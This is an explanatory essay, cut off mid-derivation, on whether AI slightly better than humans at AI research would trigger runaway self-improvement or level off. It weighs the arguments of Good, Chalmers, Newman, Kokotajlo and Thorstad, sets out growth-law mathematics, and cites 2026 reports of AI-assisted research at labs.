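# Whether mildly superhuman AI would set off runaway self-improvement or level off

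## The self-improvement loop and the question it raises

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which can then help build even better ones. AI companies already work partly this way. Their models write much of the code and run many of the experiments behind the next models, and each new model can do somewhat more of the work than the last.

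Researchers disagree about what will happen once AI becomes slightly better than people at designing AI. Progress might keep accelerating until AI is far beyond any human. Or the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than AI's ability to find them, so that progress slows and perhaps stops a little above the human level.

### Good's argument and its hidden step

The classic argument for acceleration comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

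An earlier version, in Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), describes the mechanism in more detail. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby, then, for a small percentage more money, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He also considered a "ceiling" that would leave machines useful but uninspired, but did not expect one. In a note, he wondered whether a brain beyond a certain size would run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can.

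The weak point in the argument is the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to make it. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010), a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The argument depends on this thesis to get from "AI+", a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, to "AI++", one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

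The thesis could fail in several ways. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started. Chalmers replies that the thesis only has to hold for enough steps, perhaps a hundred, to reach AI++.

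Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers design still faster ones. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Either explosion could happen without the other. Good's conclusion requires large enough gains and short enough rounds, so in 2013 Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, recast the argument as a question about growth rates, asking how much a mind gains by using its thinking to build better minds. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the objection in economic terms, pointing out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds the process back.

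### One turn of the loop in 2026

A company such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts with a finished model and runs many copies of it as agents, programs that can work on a computer for hours with little supervision. Researchers give the agents goals, and the agents write code, launch small training runs and report the results. Researchers keep whatever works (a better training method, cleaner data, a fix for crashing jobs) and add it to the training process for the next model. The company trains that model, checks it and sets it to work on its successor.

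Companies now describe their products in these terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it credited the model with helping to engineer itself. According to the *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on November 30, 2026, agents propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

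*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), is the most detailed public account of the division of labour. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say that figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

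Code is only part of the job. Anthropic also tests how well Claude runs experiments by giving each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This comparison with the human is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself, which depends heavily on how much slack the starting code contained and is far larger than the speedups in real training runs.

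In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

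People still have an edge in choosing what to do next, and Anthropic tried to measure that too. It deliberately chose 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

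So a large part of the loop already runs on AI, and this has sped up progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before.

Whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. According to a METR note, some people apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to full autonomy. Anthropic and AISI both mean full autonomy. Clark has elsewhere distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI steadily multiplies a laboratory's productivity. Here the term covers any such feedback, weak or strong. This broad definition separates automation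 from acceleration, which people often conflate, since a laboratory with no human researchers could still make slower progress if good ideas ran short.

### What goes into AI research

The loop acts on some of the inputs to AI research and leaves others alone. Human labour is the familiar input. AI labour depends both on how capable the models are and on how many copies a company can afford to run. Both kinds of researcher need computing power, or compute, which does three different jobs:

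- Research compute runs experiments. An estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute here.
- Training compute produces a new model. Final training runs took the other 10% or so.
- Inference compute runs finished models, including those that work as AI researchers. Companies publish little about how much they use for this, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

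The remaining input is data, meaning the text, problems and practice tasks that models learn from. AI assistance speeds up research, but Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that it does not directly bring a company more chips or data.

AI progress comes from hardware, meaning more or better chips, and from software, meaning algorithms, training methods and data that get more out of the same chips. GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, so most of the improvement came from compute. On the software side, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Some software improvements let a model do the same things with less compute, and others let it do new things. The two kinds overlap, because a company can use the compute it saves to train a larger,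 more capable model.

The research organisation Forethought analyses software as a separate feedback loop. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of hardware stayed constant. Hardware would not stay constant in reality, since the world's AI computing capacity has lately grown about 3.3-fold a year, but holding it constant shows whether the software feedback can drive progress by itself. Software is also where feedback could act soonest. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two slower loops, in which AI improves chip technology and then chip production. The production loop requires new factories, which take longer to build than the software loop's new models take to train. Better AI also earns revenue that buys more chips, which creates another loop.

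### Four ways the loop could run

Suppose every round of the loop takes the same time and capability starts at 1. The gains below are invented to show how the possible outcomes differ.

| Outcome | Gain in successive rounds | Capability after ten rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | 10%, 12%, 14%, 16%… | 5.6 | Grows faster and faster |
| Steady exponential growth | 10% every time | 2.6 | Doubles about every seven rounds |
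| Slowing down | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 1.33 | Passes every level, ever more slowly |
| Levelling off | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 1.21 | Never passes about 1.21 |

A runaway, or intelligence explosion, is progress that keeps accelerating through its own feedback, even with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which a modelled capability reaches infinity in finite time. Steady exponential growth is the narrow boundary between accelerating and slowing progress.

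People often confuse slowing down with levelling off, but only the levelling series has a ceiling. In the slowing series capability keeps growing without limit, though it takes about 620 rounds to double and some 640,000 to quadruple, which may for practical purposes look like a halt. Both series start with gains of 10% and then 5%, so an observer who had seen only those two rounds could not tell which was under way.

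The length of the rounds also matters. If each round took less time than the one before, a constant 10% gain per round would become a runaway when measured in calendar time. If improvement has a ceiling, however, shorter rounds would only bring the system to it sooner.

A runaway also doesn't have to last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up work on one part of the problem until little room for improvement remains there. For example, if the low-level code that drives the chips is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Physical law presumably stops every runaway eventually. Chalmers accepts this but doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can therefore also believe in a ceiling. The dispute is about whether progress fades at a modestly superhuman level or only after AI has gone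 far beyond it.

### Mildly superhuman AI as the test case

From here on, "mildly superhuman AI" means AI that is modestly better at AI research than the best human researchers. It falls well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses people at everything. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists finer gradations, including two from the AI 2027 forecast. A "superhuman AI researcher" does the job of the best human researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is vastly better than the best human. Mildly superhuman AI is slightly more capable than the first and much less capable than the second.

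"Mildly" describes the quality of the work, not its quantity. One definition in Cunningham's collection has 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Such a laboratory would have vastly more research labour than any today, even if no system had better ideas than the laboratory's best human scientist. One point in dispute is whether that much labour can make up for its modest quality.

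This level is the natural place to test Good's argument. Below it, human researchers supply much of the progress, so even very fast progress doesn't show what AI could do without them. A system far above it would already have settled the question. Just past the human level, the next improvement has to come mainly from the AI, and what follows depends on how large that improvement is. If a system slightly better than the best researchers can build a successor that is better again by at least as much, and at least as quickly, self-improvement continues. If each improvement leads to a smaller one, progress may level off close to the human level, as the software engineer Steve Newman has argued it might.

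## The argument that improvement may level off, and the replies

Newman (2023), in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, accepts the first half of Good's argument, that each generation of AI could design a better one and so supply more research effort than the last. But Newman thinks the effort needed for the next improvement will probably rise too, because researchers make the easy discoveries first, and because as a system becomes more complex and finely tuned, each change takes more work and achieves less. The outcome depends on whether the effort supplied or the effort needed rises faster. If the effort needed rises faster, each generation will improve on its predecessor by less, and improvement may level off.

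In the comments below the essay on the forum LessWrong, Newman gave an example in which ten million copies of a future GPT-8 with an IQ of 180 design a GPT-9 with an IQ of 190, ten million copies of GPT-9 then design a successor with an IQ of 195, and the series settles at 200. This is mathematically possible, but nothing in the essay shows that gains would shrink this quickly. Gains that shrink more slowly can still add up without limit, so the argument as it stands supports slowing down better than levelling off.

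Newman expects AI at the human level to speed up research without setting off runaway self-improvement. He reasons that automating half the tasks in AI research is loosely like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90% is like multiplying it by ten, because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Once AI can do everything, the supply of chips limits the number of researchers. His rough guess is 140,000 AI researchers, which would do the work of perhaps a million people because they work around the clock and waste little time. Only 10,000 people had worked on the research before. But the computing power they share would grow more slowly than their numbers, so they couldn't test all of their ideas, and human-written training data would be losing its value. Newman also wonders whether some complexity limit makes intelligence much above the human level very hard to reach,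 just as reaching orbit would be nearly impossible if Earth were somewhat larger. He could imagine progress going twice as fast for several years, or only keeping its existing pace a little longer.

He leaves both outcomes open once AI passes the human level. Hundreds of thousands of AI researchers more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann would produce a great many ideas, and capabilities might start to accelerate within months or years. Or improvement might level off as further progress got harder, probably while AI was still only modestly superhuman.

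### How much Newman claims

In the original version of the essay, on his own blog, Newman wrote that the loop "probably won't be explosive, and could easily peter out". In the LessWrong version, he wrote only that it "might converge rather than diverge", and he defended this claim when readers objected. He called a runaway plausible, but complained that people treat it as a mathematical certainty. They reason that AI will speed up AI research and that the process can repeat indefinitely, so an explosion must follow. That conclusion also depends on an assumption about how much capability each unit of research adds.

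Newman mainly argues that a runaway is not inevitable, which is a much weaker claim than saying it won't happen. He also made two firmer predictions, that human-level AI would not set off an explosion and that a takeoff was unlikely in the near to medium term. Those predictions depend on his view of AI in 2023 as well as on the general argument.

### Widgets, teachers and evolution

Newman opens with a parable about a manufacturer that reinvests its profits in research until it makes everything on Earth and colonises other planets. No real company has managed this, and he explains why with an example. A company that spends $10 million a year making widgets spends $5 million on research that makes the process 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. The research takes over 16 years to pay for itself, or longer with interest, so the savings can't fund an accelerating loop.

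This example shows that a feedback loop can work and still be too slow to matter, but it doesn't show that the loop would fade. The research earns 6 cents a year on the dollar. If every further dollar of research earned the same, and the company reinvested it all, its annual savings would double about every 12 years until there was little cost left to cut. For the loop to fade before then, the next 3% saving would have to cost more than the last, and the example gives no evidence on whether it would.

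Of Newman's other analogies, chip design is closer to AI than teaching is. Teachers train the next generation of teachers without causing runaway growth in teaching ability, but Newman himself thinks human intelligence limits teaching, and training teachers doesn't raise human intelligence. AI that improves AI works directly on the limiting factor. In chip design, better chips run the design software faster. Chips improved exponentially for decades, but only because the industry drastically increased its research spending, so the loop helped without sustaining itself.

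Readers argued most about evolution. Fitter species have larger populations, which produce more useful mutations, and evolution also improves its own mechanisms, such as mutation rates and mate choice. Newman observed that this had not led to a biological singularity. One reader countered that life, brains and farming had each sped history up enormously, and that an explosion doesn't feel special from inside. Another objected that 3.5 billion years was too long for an explosion. A third replied that the relevant brains had appeared within the last ten million years, and that humans had reached the Moon within the last hundred. Newman conceded that some of these loops were still running, but said he had only meant that loops often stop, as a forest fire does when it runs out of fuel. Hardly anyone would deny that loops have limits, but it is much harder to show that the limit on AI self-improvement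 is low.

The comparison with companies drew the strongest objections. One objection was that companies stop growing for reasons unrelated to the returns on research. Governments break up monopolies, successful firms neglect new kinds of business, and each layer of management weakens the incentives of the people below it. Copies of one AI system might have few of these problems. Another reader thought Newman had chosen the wrong unit of comparison. Even a rich company does a tiny part of the world's research, and its discoveries soon reach its competitors. Humanity as a whole has also reinvested in research, and it has grown exponentially for centuries.

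Newman replied that even without antitrust law, a company's strengths in one field might not carry over to the next, as Google's strengths in search did not carry over to social networks. This is a reasonable answer about companies, but the dispute over AI concerns a whole technology, so humanity's research is a better comparison. That research has not levelled off, though this doesn't show that AI would keep improving, because the number of human researchers also grew enormously.

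### Kokotajlo's reply

The most substantial reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast. He agreed that a shortage of computing power would hold AI researchers back, but argued that labour would be plentiful and could partly make up for it. He guessed that if his colleagues had AI that was exactly as good as they were at everything and a hundred times faster, their projects would advance about ten times as fast.

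After that, quality would begin to count. Kokotajlo thought it made a huge difference in science, with the greatest geniuses achieving more in a year than a scientist at the 90th percentile does in a lifetime. He therefore expected a tenfold speedup when AI first matched human researchers, then quickly a hundredfold and a thousandfold one. He also estimated that once AI was as good as an OpenAI employee, algorithms could still improve by at least several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

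These were an insider's impressions, not measurements, and even in his thought experiment, a hundred times the speed produces only ten times the progress. The comparison with geniuses may also exaggerate, because part of what a genius achieves in a year is getting there slightly before someone else. Another participant noted, while making a different point, that several people sometimes make the same invention in the same year, and the first to reach the patent office gets the credit.

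Kokotajlo's point about copies exposes a gap in Newman's illustration, which gives GPT-9 the same ten million copies as GPT-8. Better software usually makes a model of given ability cheaper to run, so the company could afford more copies, and total research effort might keep growing even as the gains in IQ shrank. If several orders of magnitude of improvement remain, a loop could also go a long way before levelling off. But a thousandfold gain in efficiency lets a company run a thousand times as many copies, or train a model as if it had a thousand times the compute. It doesn't make a model a thousand times as clever, and how much capability it adds is a separate question.

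Kokotajlo saw basically no reason to expect a barrier near the human level, since humans had not kept evolving greater intelligence until they reached a limit. Others pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo quickly went far beyond the best professionals. Newman answered that computers' lead over people is overwhelming in multiplication but smaller in Go, and might be smaller still in open-ended work. He accepted most of what Kokotajlo had said, but still thought it possible that progress would become harder just as AI outgrew the human examples it had learned from.

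### Newman's forecasts three years later

Part of the essay, written in 2023, forecasts a period that has now passed. Newman expected self-improvement to have a minimal effect in the near term. He wrote that coding assistants could take over little of the work of AI research, and that if a shortage of junior-level coding were holding AI companies back, they would just hire more junior coders. He also expected progress in generative AI to level off well short of superhuman ability, then resume once researchers had added memory and iterative exploration, perhaps by abandoning large language models for something else.

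The language-model agents that now write most of Anthropic's code can explore iteratively, and this required no such change. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that Google DeepMind has said one of its models made its own training more efficient. But people are still closely involved. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers had to check AI-written code line by line, and one interviewee warned that an AI unable to judge its own results might stop after one round of self-improvement. The obstacle would then be a failure to recognise improvements, rather than the shortage of them that Newman describes.

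Newman's later writing pays more attention to what AI can already do. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) criticised the AI 2027 forecast for assuming that AI would eventually speed up AI research 2,000-fold. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole, so such a large speedup requires AI to accelerate almost every activity. The forecasters replied that their milestones already covered everything researchers do, and Newman conceded that he had misunderstood them. A few weeks later, in *When Decades Become Days* (2025), he still allowed that the easy ways to advance AI might run out. He also mentioned the argument that AI might have little room to outdo experts at messy tasks such as forecasting and persuasion. By November 2025, in *Hyperproductivity*, he was describing teams who reported that their output with AI agents rose every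 week, with no limit in sight.

### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's attack on it

Newman is in effect doubting the proportionality thesis. In Chalmers's formulation, if one system is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. If this holds at every step, each generation is at least 10% more intelligent than the last, and intelligence grows a hundredfold within 49 generations. The thesis compares finished designs, so it already accounts for the rising difficulty of design. Newman's series violates it at the first step, because GPT-9 is 5.6% more intelligent than GPT-8, but the best system it can design is only 2.6% more intelligent than the best GPT-8 can design.

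Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replies briefly that a 10% gain in intellectual ability would probably lead to breakthroughs, and therefore to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. He cites Alan Turing as evidence, whose fairly small advantage over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

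Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two criticisms of Turing's example. First, it is a single case from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that the thesis holds through a long series of improvements. Second, it confuses intelligence with the ability to design things, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but no better at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right, at least to the extent that Turing's example is almost no evidence of what happens just above the human level.

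Thorstad also challenges the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. These are essentially Newman's two quantities. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, on the grounds that capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, citing economists who found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

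That undermines Bostrom's assumption, at least for hardware. But it doesn't rule out acceleration, because effort can grow faster than intelligence. If better models are also cheaper to run, a company can have more AI researchers as well as smarter ones, and progress can speed up even if recalcitrance rises somewhat.

### Thorstad's other reasons for doubt

Thorstad attacks a strong hypothesis, that AI's intelligence will keep accelerating until it exceeds the average human's by orders of magnitude. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and warns against extrapolating from fast growth. For example, a model published in 1960 had world population reaching infinity by 2026, but the projections he cites have it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

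One reply is that accelerating growth has a long precedent, since the growth rate of the world economy appears to have risen over the very long run. This helps only a little, because population growth had the same kind of precedent until it slowed. A better reply is that a runaway needn't be as extreme as Thorstad supposes. He concentrates on hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. Evidence against hyperbolic growth doesn't rule out this class.

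Like Newman, Thorstad expects good ideas to become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. He argues that using AI researchers doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher. That is true, but a growing number of better researchers can still make discoveries faster, even as the problems get harder. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns, and Forethought thinks the empirical evidence suggests that feedback could overcome them. Even so, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives only about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress, which is much less confident than Good's "unquestionably".

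Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is mathematical. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process become almost instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. This limits how quickly AI could get through a fixed list of experiments. But AI might also choose better experiments, or find ways to learn as much from smaller ones, so the amount learned per experiment could rise even if each takes as long as ever. Whether that would be enough to offset the bottleneck is an empirical question.

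He also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms wide, packing them more densely creates dangerous heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But a software loop can run on existing chips, and such limits give no particular reason to expect growth to end near the human level.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

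Whether improvement appears to level off depends much on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers admits that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of the same scale. But the argument for a self-improvement loop can do without a scale of intelligence, because the loop runs on research effort. If better software halves the cost of running an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many, even if each one is hardly any cleverer than before. The loop would then continue, but it might produce a huge workforce of mildly superhuman researchers instead of a mind as far above people as people are above mice.

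### Who has to prove what

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, and thinks it should be uncontroversial that their hypothesis is false. Chalmers divides the burden, asking proponents to show that no obstacle will stop the process and opponents to identify one that will.

The burden of proof depends on the claim. Anyone who calls a runaway inevitable has to rule out every way in which returns could diminish, so one coherent counterexample is enough to refute them, and Newman has one. The weaker claim that a runaway is likely requires evidence that research effort will grow faster than the difficulty of further improvement over many rounds. Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom didn't supply that evidence.

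But those who predict that AI will level off at a modestly superhuman level have to explain why progress would stop there and not after a thousandfold improvement. Examples of other loops that stopped don't show where this one would. In Newman's argument, the explanation would have to come from his two reasons for a stop near the human level, which are the declining value of human-written data and a possible complexity limit. He presents the second as no more than conceivable.

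In January 2026, the workshop report *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that specialists broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible but disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would soon settle the question, because each camp can fit the same data to its own assumptions about how AI research works.

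## The mathematics of loops that speed up, slow down or stop

Both camps can fit the same data partly because equations that give nearly the same results at first can give very different ones later.

### Gains that shrink from round to round

In Newman's illustration, GPT-8 and its successors have IQs of 180, 190, 195 and so on, approaching 200. Each gain is half the one before, so the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many generations follow.

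Now suppose the gains are 10 points, then a half of 10, a third of 10, a quarter of 10, and so on. The first three models again have IQs of 180, 190 and 195, but GPT-11 reaches 198.3 and GPT-12 passes 200. Mathematicians call 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … the harmonic series, and it has no limit. This is because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the eight after that, and so on without end. The total eventually passes any number, but it grows slowly. IQ reaches 220 with GPT-39 and 280 with GPT-12,375.

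Whether a series levels off depends on how fast its steps shrink. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that if the gain in round n shrinks as 1/n, the total grows without limit, but if it shrinks as 1/n to any fixed power above 1, the total levels off. With a power of 1.01, the total never exceeds about 100 times the first gain. Yet even after a thousand rounds, the gains are only about 7% smaller than in the 1/n series, a difference that no realistic measurement of AI progress could detect.

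### The growth law

Most models replace separate rounds with smooth growth, which is simpler but hides the time each round takes. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes the strength of the feedback. If p is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress. If p is 2, it quadruples the speed, and if p is 0.5, it raises the speed by about 41%. If p is 0, the speed stays the same, and if p is negative, progress slows even in absolute terms. (Ord and some others write r for this exponent, but r has a different meaning below.)

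A small gain dA takes time dA/(kA^p). Adding up these times shows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

| p | Growth over time | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | As the square root of time | 4 times | No |
| 0 | In a straight line | 2 times | No |
| 0.5 | As the square of time | 1.41 times | No |
| 1 | Exponential | The same | No |
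| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 0.71 times | Yes |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 0.5 times | Yes |

Starting from a level A₀, the full solution for any p other than 1 is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

and for p = 1 it is A₀e^(kt). When p is above 1, the quantity in square brackets shrinks with time and reaches zero at a definite date, at which A becomes infinite. That date is the mathematical singularity. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, so infinitely many of them fit into twice the time of the first. The halving is the same as in Newman's series, except that now the time is finite and the capability is not. Hardly anyone expects a real system to follow the equation all the way there. Ord doubts that anyone in the field does, and treats a singularity as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality at some earlier date.

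When p is below 1, the loop slows down, but capability still rises without limit because kA^p is positive at every level of A. One extreme entry in Ord's table of growth rates has p = −999. Even then capability keeps growing, but each doubling takes 2^1000 times as long as the last, which is a standstill for practical purposes.

"Slowing down" also refers to percentage growth. When p is 0.5, capability rises by more units each year than the year before, but by a smaller percentage, so people could reasonably disagree about whether progress is accelerating.

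Real progress won't follow an exact power law, but the main result doesn't require it to. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses a comparison argument to show that if capability A always grows at least as fast as aA^p, for some p above 1, it must reach infinity no later than A₀^(1−p)/(a(p−1)). For example, if capability starts at 1 and initially grows by at least 50% a year, it must reach infinity within 4 years when p is 1.5 and within 20 years when p is 1.1. If growth never exceeds aA^p with p at or below 1, and a stays bounded, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time. Applying the first result requires knowing that the feedback stays strong at levels of capability that nobody has observed.

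The power law also jumps straight from exponential growth to a singularity as p passes 1, which Ord shows is a peculiarity of the formula. If instead dA/dt = A log A, capability grows as an exponential of an exponential, and its doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. This is the harmonic series again, so the doublings take infinitely long in total and capability stays finite at every date. Ord finds this formula plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they benefit a little from one another's work.

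If a laboratory's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, progress would accelerate for ever without reaching a singularity. Such growth is still a runaway, though Jafari and colleagues use the word only for growth that does reach a singularity.

### How a ceiling enters the equations

Getting a true ceiling requires a different kind of equation. The simplest takes exponential growth and subtracts a damping term:

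dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The second term is tiny while A is far below K. As A approaches K, the two terms come closer to cancelling, and growth stops at K. This is logistic growth, the S-curve of an animal population that multiplies until it runs out of space. The percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K), so it falls in a straight line as capability rises.

If the ceiling is a thousand times the present level, a tenfold rise in capability lowers the growth rate by only about 1%, so growth would look purely exponential. If the ceiling is twice the present level, the damping has already halved the growth rate. With this kind of damping, a low ceiling should therefore be noticeable early. But Ord allows any damping term that starts near zero and eventually catches up with growth, and such a term could stay negligible until capability is just below the ceiling.

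A ceiling on capability doesn't prevent a runaway below it. With p = 2 and the same damping factor, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K), and the percentage growth rate rises until A reaches half of K. If K is a thousand times the starting level, capability doubles almost nine times, each time faster than the last, before the percentage growth rate peaks.

Newman's series has an even simpler equation, dA/dt = c(200 − A), in which the speed of progress is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling. In both this equation and the logistic equation, the modeler has to choose the ceiling, K. Evidence that each improvement takes more effort than the last is evidence about the growth law, but choosing K requires a separate argument.

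That also limits what we can conclude from the economists' models. Ord points out that they represent diminishing returns with a power law, which has no ceiling, so diminishing returns alone can never halt growth in them. Because this result follows from the choice of formula, it isn't evidence about whether AI will level off.

### From research effort to the growth law

The exponent p summarizes all of AI research in one number. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a toy model to show what determines it. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. But if each doubling takes only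 one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after eight months.

Improvements get harder to find in both versions. The line between speeding up and slowing down falls where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers has also doubled and the work takes the same amount of time.

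The standard equation for this contest comes from the economist Charles Jones, who was thinking about human researchers. Earlier models had made a country's growth rate proportional to its number of researchers, so a growing research workforce implied ever faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this didn't fit the record of the industrialised economies, and proposed a modified model. In the notation that Ord uses, its central equation is

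dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In the AI version it is software efficiency, meaning how much research work a given amount of computing power can do.
- L is research labour, and δ converts it into progress.
- λ (lambda) measures duplication. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because they get in each other's way or make the same discoveries.
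- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, each researcher improves the technology by a constant percentage per year. If it is 1, each adds a constant absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. The numerator represents research effort and the denominator represents the difficulty of further progress, the two quantities that Newman compared in words.

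If L stays constant and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. As Jones (1998) explains in *Growth*, exponential growth therefore can't last unless the population keeps growing. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at the rate (λ/β)n. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 2, increasing the number of researchers by 4% a year eventually leads to 2% annual growth in technology.

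AI changes this because better software provides more researchers. If C is the computing power that runs AI researchers, then the amount of AI labour is

L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

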